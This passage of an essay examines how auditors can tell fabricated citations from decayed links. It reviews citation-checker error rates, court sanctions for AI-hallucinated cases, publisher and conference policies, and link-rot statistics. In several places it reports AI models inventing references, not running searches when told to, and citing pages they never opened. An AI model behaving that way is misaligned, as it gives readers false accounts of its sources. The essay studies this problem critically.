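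A gap in a database can cast suspicion on a real paper. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) describes a free web tool that searches Crossref first. If the best match scores below 70 or has any discrepancy, the tool also queries OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, another large index. In the published outline of the program, the tool confirms an author only if all three databases list that person, and it labels everyone else a potential fabricated author. If one database returns nothing for a real paper, the tool would therefore flag every author. Abbonato's prose describes a milder rule, which the working tool may follow, that flags names only one database lists. Even that rule would flag every author of a real paper missing from two of the databases.

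Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, show how much a checker's score depends on the references in the test. They built a benchmark from clean, official reference records and altered some of them to create fakes. They also collected a second set from real manuscripts, with the errors and odd formatting that such references have. These are the shares of real references that each system called fake:

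| System | Benchmark (3,586 real references) | Real manuscripts (2,889 real references) |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues' system | 3.8% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.2% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.8% | 26.2% |
| GPTZero | 17.4% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 47.7% |

GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 1,379 real references as fabricated in the real manuscripts but none in the benchmark, yet Shi and colleagues describe the two sets as consistent. Their statistical test covers only the fakes, of which GPTZero caught 72.4% in both sets, so it can't detect a change in how a system treats real references. They also found that commercial models did not reliably run a search even when explicitly told to, so some of the 1,379 may belong under "not checked". Even their own system, the best on real manuscripts, was wrong about a quarter of the references it flagged there.

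GPTZero, which sells its detector to customers including universities and conferences, reports a far lower error rate. In *How does GPTZero's Hallucination Check detector work*, Shmatko and Esau ran it on 419 references from published papers, and it classified two (0.5%) as fake and 26 as partial matches. This is hard to reconcile with the 47.0% in the table. The two teams used different references and may have meant different things by "fake", and each had its own system to promote.

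GPTZero's detector classes a citation as fake if it consists only of a web address that is broken or leads to an empty page. A decayed reference in that form therefore gets the same label as an invented one. Shmatko and Esau warn, however, that a scan "provides evidence; it is not an oracle", and the product shows users softer wording than the internal labels.

Some tests can't show whether a checker wrongly flags genuine references. In *Hallucination Detector* (2026), a checker caught 94 of 100 known fabrications, but the test included only fabrications, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100.

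### Rare fabrications and false alarms

Even if a detector wrongly flags only 0.5% of real references, most of its flags could be wrong when fabrication is as rare as İlter found. In 10,000 references, 14 would be fabricated. GPTZero's detector caught 94.2% of the fakes in a deliberately difficult set, so it might catch 13 of the 14. It would also flag about 48 of the 9,986 real references, so more than three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. This estimate is rough because the 0.5% rests on only two errors.

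Checkers do much better where fabrication is common, as it is in chatbot-written references. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), a model with web search rechecked 75 citations that an automated pipeline had classed as hallucinated and found that eight were real. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), a manual check upheld 88% of the "fabricated" labels on model-written citations, but only 43% of the "unresolved" labels.

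What a failed lookup shows therefore depends on where the reference came from, as it does with a missing snapshot. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from academic search tools that retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. Tay concluded that such tools almost never invent references, though they pass on small errors from their indexes. If a lookup fails for one of their references, an error in the checker or the index is a more likely cause than fabrication.

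### What conferences do with a flag

GPTZero's tool flagged 90 of 300 submissions to ICLR 2026 for at least one citation that seemed not to exist, and human reviewers confirmed 50 of them. Without that review, the other 40 could have been rejected, because ICLR treats hallucinated references as an ethics violation. The proportion confirmed was even lower in *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of papers on language technology. Hand checks of candidate references in 2,950 papers confirmed fabrications in nearly 300.

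The organisers of ACL 2026, a leading conference in the same field, rejected over 100 papers they had already accepted. According to ACL's statement, an automated system flagged references and experts then reviewed every flag. The statement doesn't give the number of flags the experts dismissed.

EACL, a sister conference, has GPTZero screen every reference in submissions for 2027, and senior committee members check the ones it flags. A single "unverifiable" reference may lead to rejection and bar all of the paper's authors from the 2027 and 2028 conferences. Much depends on how carefully the committee checks, because "unverifiable" describes the result of a search, and 19 of the works that İlter reviewed were real but missing from the indexes.

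*GhostCite* (2026) describes a thorough search for a paper called "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications", which a reference placed at OSDI 2021, a computer systems conference. Researchers could not find the paper in Google Scholar or DBLP, so they went through the complete conference proceedings and confirmed that it was not there. They could be sure because the proceedings list every paper from that conference. An auditor is unlikely to find a similarly complete list of a city council's former web pages.

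### The argument from volume

Supporters of automatic checking reply that people can't check references fast enough. Fortune (2026) reports that the main track of NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025, up from 12,343 two years earlier. If each had 40 references, there would be about 860,000 to check, which would take more than 28,000 hours at two minutes each. Abbonato adds that generating a plausible citation now takes almost no effort, while readers, reviewers and editors still have to do the work of checking it.

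Programs are cheap to run. Russinovich and colleagues scanned one conference with RefChecker for about $0.04 per paper. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) presents a tool that checks a paper in seconds on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection. But both were among the tools that flagged between a quarter and just over half of the real references in Badalova and Mayr's test.

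Newer systems may be more careful. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) introduces CiteTracer, which has a separate class for ambiguous references and was 96–98% accurate. On one kind of reference with too little evidence for a firm verdict, it was right 99.4% of the time, compared with 3.9% for GPT-5.5. In CiteAudit, GPT-5.2 did far worse on real manuscripts than on the benchmark, so it would be worth testing CiteTracer on references that its developers did not choose.

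The volume of references is a convincing reason to automate the first pass, and İlter still recommends that submission systems verify references automatically. But it doesn't justify letting a program make the accusation of fabrication. A match with a record is fairly good evidence that a work exists, so a program can clear matched references in bulk and leave the rest to people. İlter's second program left only 3.5% of the references for manual review. A checker that flags half of all real references would save reviewers far less work.

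This division of labour suits journal articles better than web pages. İlter set aside 340 blog posts, model cards, software pages and similar items because the audit was about scholarly works. In a report on urban flooding, most of the references may be web pages like these. Scholarly databases could confirm few of them, so an auditor would have to investigate nearly every dead link by hand.

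## The view that decay is no defence for whoever cites

The archive test and the careful search both leave the auditor to find out whether a source ever existed. On the third view, that job belongs to whoever published the reference. When the link to the council's flood page fails, the auditor asks the person or company that signed the report for the page. A saved copy, a snapshot or the page's new address will do. If the signatory can't supply any of these, the reference has failed, and it makes little difference whether the council deleted the page or a language model invented it.

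### The case for a duty to produce the source

If a report cites a web page for the cost of a flood barrier and the reader can't open the page, the reader can't check the cost. The report's claim is no better supported if the page once existed than if it never did.

The writer is also best placed to show whether a cited page existed. Someone who consulted a web page last month could have saved a copy in a few seconds. The auditor would have to prove that the page never existed, which may be impossible for a council website.

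The strongest argument for this view is about incentives. If auditors excuse any reference whose writer says the page has gone, someone who invented a source can say the same, with little risk of contradiction if the supposed page was on a small site that web archives rarely capture. Auditors can check how often real links die, but that rate can't show whether a particular page existed. If writers must produce the source even when the link is dead, they gain nothing by blaming the web, and honest writers have a reason to save what they cite.

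Jessica (2026) makes a similar argument about accidents in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a blog post about the NeurIPS conference. An outside analysis found at least 53 NeurIPS 2025 papers with one or more hallucinated references. The NeurIPS board replied that the content of such papers was "not necessarily invalidated", since an author might only have asked a model to format a citation. Jessica thinks this answer encourages authors to keep risking unchecked output, and that a conference should treat invented references as seriously as invented experimental results.

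These arguments support a modest duty better than a strict one. Under the modest duty, a publisher who can't produce a source removes the reference and either finds other support for the claim or drops the claim. The strict duty adds a penalty, which makes it harder to ignore why the source can't be produced.

### How courts apply it

Courts have gone furthest in demanding the source itself. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, a dispute over a fireworks show, the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, found over two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact in two lawyers' briefs (Judge Bush, 2026). Before deciding on a penalty, the court ordered the lawyers to supply a copy of every case they had cited, from the commercial databases Westlaw or LexisNexis, with the quoted passages highlighted. It also ordered them to say whether they had used generative AI and how they had checked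 their citations.

The lawyers supplied nothing and replied that the order was void because no judge had signed it, and that it was meant to harass them. The court made them pay their opponents' legal fees, double costs and $15,000 each, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyers Citing Nonexistent Cases Ordered to Pay Opponents' Attorney Fees, Double Costs* (2026).

The origin of the fake cases did not matter to the judges. Bush quoted an earlier California ruling that a lawyer must read and verify every citation before it goes into a court filing, whether it came from generative AI "or any other source". This goes beyond a duty to produce the source, because a lawyer could download a case after being ordered to produce it, without ever having read it.

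Fault did affect the penalty, however. The federal rule on frivolous appeals lets a court award costs and fees even when nobody meant harm. For any further penalty, the judges had to use the court's inherent authority, which requires bad faith or something close to it. They inferred bad faith partly from the lawyers' refusal to explain themselves. They did not count typos and sloppy citations, because carelessness alone could explain those.

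The lawyer Heather Hersh came closer to blaming the web in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, which the Fifth Circuit, another appeals court, decided in February. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) lists 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in Hersh's brief. Hersh said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases" and, when the judges asked which ones, named six services.

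The judges then checked the services and found that Google Scholar has no case summaries that could have contained the false quotations. CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw have summaries, but they didn't contain the quotations. The other two services were generative AI products. Elrod concluded that Hersh had used AI to write much or all of the brief and had not verified it, and ordered her to pay $2,500. Legal Newsline reports that Hersh might have avoided the sanction by being honest.

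Hersh's excuse was easy to test because the cases were real and the services she named were still online. If she had blamed a summary from a blog that had since closed, the judges could not have looked for it there. They could still have relied on Elrod's separate finding that Hersh never pointed the court to any of the summaries.

Other rulings also held lawyers responsible for what they filed, whoever or whatever had written it. Bloomberg Law's *Patent Lawyers Sanctioned for AI-Made Errors in Overstock Suit* (2026) reports that a Kansas judge sanctioned several lawyers in February for signing filings that contained fabricated authority. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* describes a case in which a lawyer admitted that ChatGPT had generated seven nonexistent cases in her brief. The Tenth Circuit sanctioned her even though she said she had not intended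 to mislead anyone.

### Why a reported decision is hard to lose

None of these lawyers could plausibly have blamed link rot for a missing case. A reported decision is published in a series of law reports, and its citation gives its place in that series instead of a web address. For example, "857 F.3d 246" means page 246 of volume 857 of the Federal Reporter's third series. Law libraries hold the printed volumes, and commercial databases and several free websites hold copies of the text. A lawyer could honestly say that a decision had disappeared only if all of them had lost it.

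The same system makes it possible to prove that a case was invented, because anyone can turn to the cited page and see what is there. A dead web address doesn't provide that proof. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, the brief cited a decision called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Elrod notes that the citation led to a different case.

The Fifth Circuit treats web pages differently from cases. It warns on its website that addresses "may change or disappear altogether over time", so it tries to save the web pages its opinions cite and makes the copies public. The court that disbelieved Hersh therefore accepts that links decay, and it prepares for requests to see its own sources.

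Some court decisions are harder to trace. The Fifth Circuit's website has opinions only from 1992 onwards, so readers may have to ask the clerk's office for older ones. An unreported order from a local trial court may exist only in that court's files. Even then, a lawyer can usually give a case number for the clerk to look up.

### What arXiv, conferences and COPE require

Scholarly institutions also hold authors responsible for their references, but they disagree about how much fault matters. In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) gives hallucinated references as one example. Authors can appeal. After the ban, they may post a new paper only once a reputable peer-reviewed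 journal or conference has accepted it.

Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that the last condition applies in some cases and typically ends after three such papers. Co-authors usually share responsibility if they consented to the paper. When a paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv leaves the collaboration to identify and punish the member who posted it without clearance.

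A dead link alone isn't incontrovertible evidence of fabrication, because decay would explain it too. So arXiv still has to show that a reference is fabricated before it can ban anyone. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that judging each case and answering appeals would be onerous. One study found nearly 150,000 hallucinated references in papers posted to four preprint sites in 2025. Asking authors to produce the doubtful source first would shift part of arXiv's work to them.

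ACL takes a stricter position. In its statement on the papers it rejected this year, ACL calls nonexistent references a violation "whether human-authored or LLM-generated". Those papers must now go through the normal resubmission process. NeurIPS has become stricter since its board's reply about the 2025 papers. In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) makes authors responsible for every reference and treats hallucinated citations as a violation of its Code of Conduct.

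Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, by contrast, an author's knowledge matters. The policy has no specific rule on nonexistent references, but it forbids "knowingly inaccurate statements", and an author who finds a significant error before final publication must report it and either correct or retract the paper.

ACL's statement, arXiv's announcement and the NeurIPS passage on hallucinated citations don't mention decay. ACL's phrase "non-existent literature" would not cover a web page that has disappeared. ICML defines a hallucinated reference as one for which nobody can find a document with a similar title. That could cover a page that left no copy, and so could EACL's word "unverifiable". These differences are probably accidental. Most references in conference papers are to articles with records elsewhere, so organisers have had little reason to think about lost web pages.

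Journal editors often look to the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) for advice. Eggleton (2026) reports in *Citation manipulation is on the rise. Here's how we're tackling it* that COPE's 2025 guidance supports retraction when citation manipulation has compromised the publication process. That wording fits schemes to inflate citation counts better than it fits a single invented reference. AcademicJobs' *Understanding the COPE Forum and Its Focus on Citation Practices* reports that a COPE forum in June 2026 discussed fabricated references together with irrelevant and mismatched ones. COPE also lists a guest editorial that treats decay as a maintenance problem and calls for better archiving and better ways of citing web pages.

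Eggleton, who heads research integrity at IOP Publishing, counts a broken link among the simple mistakes that an honest author can make, but also writes that "every questioned author pleads a 'carelessness' defence". If everyone gives the same explanation, an editor can learn little from it and would do better to ask for the source.

### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

In May 2025, a commission under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, published a report on children's health with more than 500 citations. According to NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist*, seven of the sources did not appear to exist. Dozens of other citations had broken links, missing or incorrect authors, or wrong issue numbers.

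Reporters at NOTUS, a news outlet, checked the journals' tables of contents and asked the supposed authors, so they did not have to infer anything from dead links. Katherine Keyes, the listed first author of a study on adolescent anxiety, said she had not written it. The cited issue of *JAMA Pediatrics* didn't contain the study, and the study's DOI link didn't work. Harold Farber denied writing an article about asthma drugs, and a Google search for its exact title led only to the government's report.

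The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, attributed the MAHA report's citation problems to "formatting issues" that did "not negate the substance of the report". Dolby reports in *The White House Blames 'Formatting Issues' for the MAHA Report's Citation Problems* that when Leavitt was asked whether AI had played a part, she said "I can't speak to that" and referred the question to the health department. The department later described the problems as minor citation and formatting errors.

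Seitz (2025) reports in *MAHA report with non-existent sources had 'formatting issues,' White House says* that Kennedy would not say who had written the MAHA report. An auditor who had to establish how the references got there would have had nobody to ask. Making the publisher responsible for the references avoids this problem, because the government had put its name to the report.

The administration then removed the nonexistent references. Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report*, compared the two versions. Tuquero counts four nonexistent titles, where NOTUS counts seven, and describes the other three problem citations as real works that the report had misrepresented. These are the changes to the passages that relied on the four titles:

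| Original claim | Nonexistent source | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| 20–25% of adolescents reported anxiety symptoms and 15–20% depressive symptoms | One article, supposedly in *JAMA Pediatrics* | Cites a 2024 report from KFF, a health policy organisation, with figures of 21% and 17% |
| Drug advertising led parents to make inappropriate requests for antidepressants | Two articles on advertising, supposedly in two other journals | Cites a 2006 study and says only that advertising "is believed to encourage greater use" |
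| Doctors overprescribe in 25–40% of mild asthma cases | One article on oral corticosteroids | Drops the figures and says there is evidence of overprescription |

### The repair test

These changes make it possible to test the White House's explanation. A formatting error affects the description of a work, so the correction should describe the same work. A decayed reference should also lead back to the same work, with the same title, author and date, at a new address or in a saved copy. If the publisher substitutes a different work, the one originally cited probably never existed.

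Mariana Figueiro told NOTUS that the same report had attributed one of her studies to the wrong journal. An editor could fix that by changing the journal's name, although the study would still not support the claim, because it was about college students and the report cited it as evidence about children. Keyes could not have supplied a correct citation for the article listed under her name, because the article does not exist.

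The test applies only to the reference. KFF's figures fall within both original ranges, so the statement about adolescents was roughly right even though its source was fabricated. The asthma claim fared worse, since the new version has no figures.

An honest writer can fail this test. If the council has deleted its flood page and no copy survives, it is sensible to cite something else, perhaps a newspaper article that gives the same cost. A substitution is much more suspicious when the missing work was a journal article, which should still appear in the journal's contents list after its link has died. An auditor should also ask the writer to explain the substitution, because an honest writer can say openly that the original has gone.

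A fabricated reference can also pass. A chimeric reference, for example, resembles a real paper, so whoever cites it can correct the title and names until they match, and the change looks like a repair. In most such cases, the auditor would have to decide how many details can change before the reference is to a different work.

The auditor also needs the original reference list for comparison. Tuquero was able to link to an archived copy of the first version, but a publisher that quietly replaces a file may leave no other trace of the earlier text. Saving the document before contacting anyone is safer.

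### What others said when someone checked

A hospital librarian in England found that 12 of the 14 references in a *Digestive Diseases and Sciences* article did not exist. The author, Marie Atallah, told the news site Retraction Watch that she had accidentally submitted the wrong draft. She said AI tools had introduced invented sources during her revisions, and she had kept some to verify later, in case they were "real but hard to find". She also mentioned a severe brain injury, as context and not as an excuse.

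Atallah then sent a new list of 21 sources, but Retraction Watch could verify only four. A third list had 25 sources, all apparently real. She said the article's text and claims had not changed. The article clearly fails the repair test, since a writer who had worked from real sources should have been able to name them the first time. She may have read them and lost track of them, but even then the published list didn't show readers what the claims were based on.

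In a dispute at a journal published by Sage, the original manuscript had correct references, but a co-author introduced errors by using ChatGPT to insert the citations and the reference list. The editor who investigated said none of the incorrect references were "fabricated", according to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference*. The earlier manuscript made it possible to show which works the incorrect references were meant to cite. In such a case, a duty to produce the source protects the people under suspicion.

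The consulting firm KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents instead of repairing it after GPTZero examined its 45 citations and found that only five accurately pointed to real sources. Another 28 had paraphrased titles or some false details, and 12 were too vague or flawed for GPTZero to tell whether a source existed. GPTZero sells a citation checker and so has an interest in such results, but KPMG did not dispute the findings in the statement quoted by Sherman (2026), in *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*. The firm said it was reviewing how the report came to be published and that it expects staff to verify sources.

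One error involved KPMG's own research. The report said that 55% of chief executives ranked AI as a top investment priority, but the firm's survey had found 71%. Link rot could not explain the discrepancy, because KPMG had the source.

None of these people or institutions claimed that a real page had since gone offline. They blamed formatting, a wrong draft, a colleague's software or case summaries in online legal databases. So there is more argument than evidence for the risk that writers will hide fabricated references behind link rot. These cases also don't show whether chatbots offer the same excuse when a user asks about a dead link.

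There are two reasons not to dismiss the risk. First, most of the references in these cases were to court decisions or journal articles, for which the excuse would have failed quickly. It would be more useful for a report that relied on web pages. Second, if someone used the excuse successfully, journalists would have no scandal to report.

### Objections to the duty

The strict version of the duty imposes the same punishment for very different conduct. Jessica describes a friend who gave a model a complete list of correct citations and asked it to fix the formatting. The model added a nonexistent paper and listed the friend as one of its authors. The friend was careless, but this hardly seems equivalent to inventing evidence for a claim. Times Higher Education reports that some scholars have suggested arXiv's one-year ban is too harsh for a first offence.

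Defenders can reply that intent is hard to prove. Eggleton writes that IOP Publishing rarely sees direct evidence of it, so a rule that required such evidence would seldom apply. The ruling in *Whiting* suggests a reasonable compromise, in which everyone bears the cost of correcting the problem but only those who acted in bad faith face further penalties. An auditor can do the first part by asking the writer for the source and requiring a correction if none arrives. Deciding on punishment requires looking into how the writer behaved, including how openly they answered.

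Honest writers of older work have a stronger complaint. Someone who cited a dozen web pages in 2008 had little reason to expect that anyone would ask for copies, and may since have retired or died. If editors deleted every reference that nobody could produce, they would lose much sound evidence. Most of those references also date from before chatbots could write them, so a chatbot is unlikely to have invented them.

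The guide in *Broken citation or academic misconduct?* (Compton, 2026) lists other innocent causes of failure, including broken DOI links and wrong details that reference managers import. Google Scholar's records can take a year or longer to update. The guide separates wrong details, wrong versions and untrustworthy venues from sources that don't appear to exist, and recommends a different response to each.

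This complaint has much less force for a report that came out last month. Its authors knew that links die and that models invent references, and saving the pages would have taken a few minutes. It seems fair to expect more from them than from someone who wrote an article in 2008. Even so, a strict duty could push writers away from small websites towards sources with a DOI, and a report on urban flooding would be worse without local councils' figures.

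For anyone who evaluates a model, the cause of a failure matters most, because invented and decayed references need different repairs, as Rao and colleagues argue. Counting every reference without a reachable source as a failure would also make the same AI-written report score worse in 2028 than in 2026, although the model that wrote it had not changed.

A developer could reduce both problems by having its system save a copy of every page it opens. The developer could then produce the source after the link had died. A missing copy would show that the system had not opened the page, but not that the page was invented. In Singha Roy and colleagues' tests, GPT Luna 5.6 cited most of its pages without opening them, so the developer would have no copies of those pages.

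## How many real links should be dead by now

When a writer blames a dead link on link rot, the plausibility of that explanation depends on how often real links die. Published estimates range from 5% to more than 80%, largely because researchers have counted different things over different periods. An auditor needs a figure for similar links, checked in the same way.

### Dead, missing or changed

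The best-known figures come from Zittrain, Albert and Lessig (2014), in *Perma*. They collected 13,697 links from three Harvard law journals in September 2012 and all 555 links in US Supreme Court opinions in June 2013. A program recorded the status code for each link. Research assistants then opened a sample of the journal links and every Court link that had returned code 200 to check whether each page still showed what the footnote cited.

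| Source of the links | Links | Error or no answer | Cited material missing, as published | Cited material missing, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court opinions | 555 | 36% | 50% | – |
| *Harvard Law Review* | 5,428 | 33% | 73% | 55% |
| *Harvard Journal of Law and Technology* | 5,911 | 35% | 66% | 57% |
| *Harvard Human Rights Journal* | 2,358 | 40% | 70% | 61% |

People usually quote this work as "70% of law journal links and 50% of Supreme Court links". Both numbers describe links that no longer show the cited material, whether or not a page loads, but they are easily mistaken for dead-link rates. Albert (2013), one of the co-authors, added to the confusion in *Perma*, a blog post about the same research, by calling 49% of the Court's links and 60–70% of the journals' "broken". The program in this study found errors for only about a third of the links, so an auditor who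 runs an automated checker and expects half to fail would excuse too many failures.

The 70% figure is probably also too high even for what it measures. The researchers sampled each status code separately, so links with errors were heavily overrepresented. Two-thirds of the *Law Review*'s links returned code 200, but these made up little more than a third of the links the assistant opened. The last column of the table corrects for this by weighting each group by its actual share of the links. These figures count every link with an error code as failing to lead to the cited material, so the real shares may be slightly lower still.

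Most of the gap between 36% and 50% for the Court was also link rot, which the return codes didn't reveal. Of the 353 links that returned code 200, 76 didn't show the cited material. Thirty-two of these redirected to another page and 29 were soft 404s. Only five led to a page whose owner had updated it. A person who opens every link will therefore find more failures than a program does, even if hardly any pages have been rewritten.

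The largest scholarly studies have the same problem of several numbers for one set of links. Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2014), in *Scholarly Context Not Found*, tested 1,059,742 links from science, technology and medicine articles published between 1997 and 2012. They left out links to other journal articles and kept those to project sites, blogs, software and similar pages. A link counted as dead if it failed twice, two weeks apart. Klein and Van de Sompel (2015), in *Reference rot in web-based scholarly communication and link decoration*, give these rates:

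| Collection | Dead links, articles from 2012 | Dead links, articles from 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 13% | 18% |
| Elsevier journals | 22% | 41% |
| PubMed Central | 14% | 36% |

The 2014 paper's headline figure, that one article in five suffers from reference rot, is a different measure. It counts an article if even one of its links is dead or has no snapshot from within 14 days of publication, so an article can be counted even if all its links work. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) cites the figure as one fifth of links rather than articles.

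Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues measured content drift across the same million links in *Scholarly Context Adrift* (2016). About 27% of the links they could process no longer returned any content. Of the 241,091 working links that had a reliable snapshot from around the time of publication, 76% led to pages that had changed. But they counted a page as unchanged only if it got the maximum score on all four of their measures of text similarity, so a new date at the bottom might be enough to count as a change. Under a looser threshold, about 60–70% of the pages cited in 2012 were still much the same in August 2015. The 76% figure therefore doesn't measure how often a working page has lost the cited fact.

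Recent legal figures are harder to find. When the North Carolina Bar Association (2025) warned its members about link rot, it relied on the Harvard numbers and a 2021 study of the *New York Times*. For scholarly work, an article in Information Today reports that 36% of links were broken in a sample of articles from 2013 to 2022. It also reports that 37% of DOIs were broken, which is surprising because DOIs are meant to keep working when a page moves. But the article describes its sample inconsistently (100 articles a year for ten years is 1,000, not 2,500), and damaged text can make good DOIs fail, as İlter's first audit showed, so it would be unwise to base an expected rate for DOIs on this figure.

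### The half-life of a link

To compare links of different ages, it helps to have a formula. The simplest model assumes that the same fraction of the surviving links dies every year. If *h* is the half-life, the time it takes for half the links to die, then:

share dead after *t* years = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*)

With a half-life of ten years, 7% of links are dead after one year, 50% after ten and 75% after twenty.

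The best public data for testing the model come from the Pew Research Center in the US. In *When Online Content Disappears*, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) took about 91,000 pages from each year's collection by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that saves large parts of the web. They tried to open the pages in October and November 2023, and counted a page as dead if its domain had disappeared or its server returned one of nine codes, including 404, 410 and 503. They counted soft 404s and most timeouts as live, so their rates of dead pages are conservative.

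Of the pages Common Crawl had saved in 2013, about 10.5 years earlier, 38% were dead. Putting these two numbers into the formula gives a half-life of about 15 years. The table compares that model's predictions with the results for every year. The last column shows predictions from a different model, explained below.

| Year of the crawl | Years until the test | Dead | Predicted with *h* = 15 | Predicted for a mixture |
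|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.5 | 8% | 2% | 7% |
| 2022 | 1.5 | 15% | 7% | 16% |
| 2021 | 2.5 | 22% | 11% | 21% |
| 2020 | 3.5 | 27% | 15% | 24% |
| 2019 | 4.5 | 32% | 19% | 27% |
| 2018 | 5.5 | 31% | 22% | 29% |
| 2017 | 6.5 | 26% | 26% | 31% |
| 2016 | 7.5 | 30% | 29% | 33% |
| 2015 | 8.5 | 31% | 32% | 34% |
| 2014 | 9.5 | 35% | 36% | 36% |
| 2013 | 10.5 | 38% | 38% | 37% |

No single half-life fits both the oldest and the newest pages in the table. A half-life of 15 years fits the older pages almost perfectly, but after six months, four times as many pages were dead as that half-life predicts. A half-life of about four years would match the 8% that were dead after six months, but then more than 80% of the 2013 pages should have died.

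A likely reason is that the web contains both short-lived and durable pages. Event listings and job adverts disappear quickly, so a growing share of the remaining pages are ones nobody has any reason to delete. The last column is based on a mixture in which 20% of pages have a half-life of one year and 80% have a half-life of 30 years. This mixture comes within about five points of every result, but it is only an illustration because other mixtures would fit about as well.

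The Pew data have their own weakness, because each row covers a different set of pages. Pages from 2017 were less likely to be dead than pages from 2019, which age alone can't explain. Common Crawl probably collected different kinds of pages in different years, so some of the apparent early loss may be due to differences between the samples.

Following the same items over time avoids this problem. Chapekis and colleagues tracked nearly five million tweets and found that 10% had disappeared within a week and 15% within a month. If tweets had kept disappearing at the first week's rate, 36% would have been gone after a month. So tweets did disappear faster at first, though web pages may behave differently.

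Howell and Burtis (2022), in *The continued problem of URL decay*, found no such slowdown. They checked 10,319 links from health care management articles of 2016 to 2018 by hand, in August 2020 and again a year later. The share unavailable rose from 27.7% to 36.1%. About 12% of the links that worked in 2020 failed over the next year, compared with an average of roughly 10% a year before then. But they counted revised pages and most paywalls as unavailable, so their figures combine link rot with content drift and lost access.

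The model also helps test dramatic claims about how quickly web pages disappear. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) repeats an old estimate by the archive's founder that web pages last 40 to 100 days on average. If pages vanished at that rate, at least 84% would be gone within six months, but Chapekis and colleagues found that only 8% were. The estimate may once have described how soon pages change, but it is no use for estimating how many links should be dead.

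The same article reports on an Old Dominion University study that sampled 27.3 million addresses the Wayback Machine had saved since 1996. About 65% of them were dead in 2023, compared with Pew's figure of 25% for all years together. Addresses up to 27 years old should have a higher death rate, but with a half-life of 15 years, it would take nearly 23 years to reach 65%. The two samples probably also contain different kinds of pages.

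Rates can be much higher still for a complete crawl of a set of websites. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) compares 15 crawls of German university sites between 2013 and 2021 and estimates that 27% of addresses turned over each year, equivalent to a half-life of 2.2 years. A constant rate fitted the data very well. But turnover isn't the same as link failure, because a page whose address still works can drop out of a crawl when other pages stop linking to it. Most of those millions of addresses were also never cited as sources.

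### Differences between sites and fields

Studies conflict on which web address endings lose the most links, which makes it hard to adjust the expected rate by ending. Howell and Burtis found the highest losses for .net (51%) and .com (46%), with .org, .gov and .edu between 32% and 35%. But in the 2021 *New York Times* study, links to specific pages on .gov and .edu sites rotted more than others. Columbia Journalism Review gives the example of whitehouse.gov, where the address never changes but each new administration replaces the content.

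Hennessey and Ge (2013), in *A cross disciplinary study of link decay*, tested 14,489 links from the abstracts of articles published between 1996 and 2010 and estimated a median life of 9.3 years. In their statistical model, each extra level in an address, such as a folder within a folder, shortened a link's expected life by about a year and a half. A site's home page tends to survive a redesign that breaks the addresses of the pages below it.

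This suggests a higher risk of decay for the city council's flood page, which would probably have had a long address on a local government site. Chapekis and colleagues found that city governments' pages were the most likely of all US government pages to contain broken links, but they don't report how often the pages themselves disappear. Their figure of 6% broken links on government sites comes from pages that were live in 2023, and most of those links led to another page on the same site, where staff can repair them. The equivalent figures for links on news sites (5%) and in Wikipedia's references (11%) also cover links of unknown age. None of these figures can be used to estimate how many pages cited on a known date should be dead by now.

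Link lifetimes also vary by field. Hennessey and Ge's medians range from 6.9 years in oncology and 7.2 in engineering to 11.4 in chemistry and 13.3 in medicine, although the estimate for medicine is very uncertain.

The field matters little for recent links but more for older ones. If we treat the median lifetimes as half-lives, 5% of oncology links and 3% of medical links would be dead after six months, compared with 63% and 41% after ten years. The choice of journal can matter more than the field. In Howell and Burtis's study, 29% of links in *Health Affairs* were unavailable, compared with 61% in *Health Care Management Review*.

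### When the clock starts

Suppose an AI system opened and cited 100 web pages in June, and an auditor tests the links in December. Every page was live in June, so any that are now dead died in the six months since, whether they first went online in 2010 or in May. The Pew figures also start from a date when each page was live, because Common Crawl had to load a page to save it, and the page's age before that is unknown. They suggest that about eight of the 100 links should be dead.

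For a ten-year-old article with 100 links, the Pew data suggest about 37 dead links, and Hennessey and Ge's median lifespan suggests about 53. Thirty dead links, which would be alarming in the AI system's report, would therefore be unremarkable in this article.

The allowance of eight dead links assumes that the system opened the pages in June. If it copied an address from a search result, the link's age should be counted from the search engine's last visit to the page. If the system opened only 19 of the pages, as GPT Luna 5.6 might have done, and the search engine had last visited the other 81 a year before, the expected number of dead links would rise from eight to about 14. For addresses that a model remembered from training data collected three years before the report, the Pew rate would be 27%.

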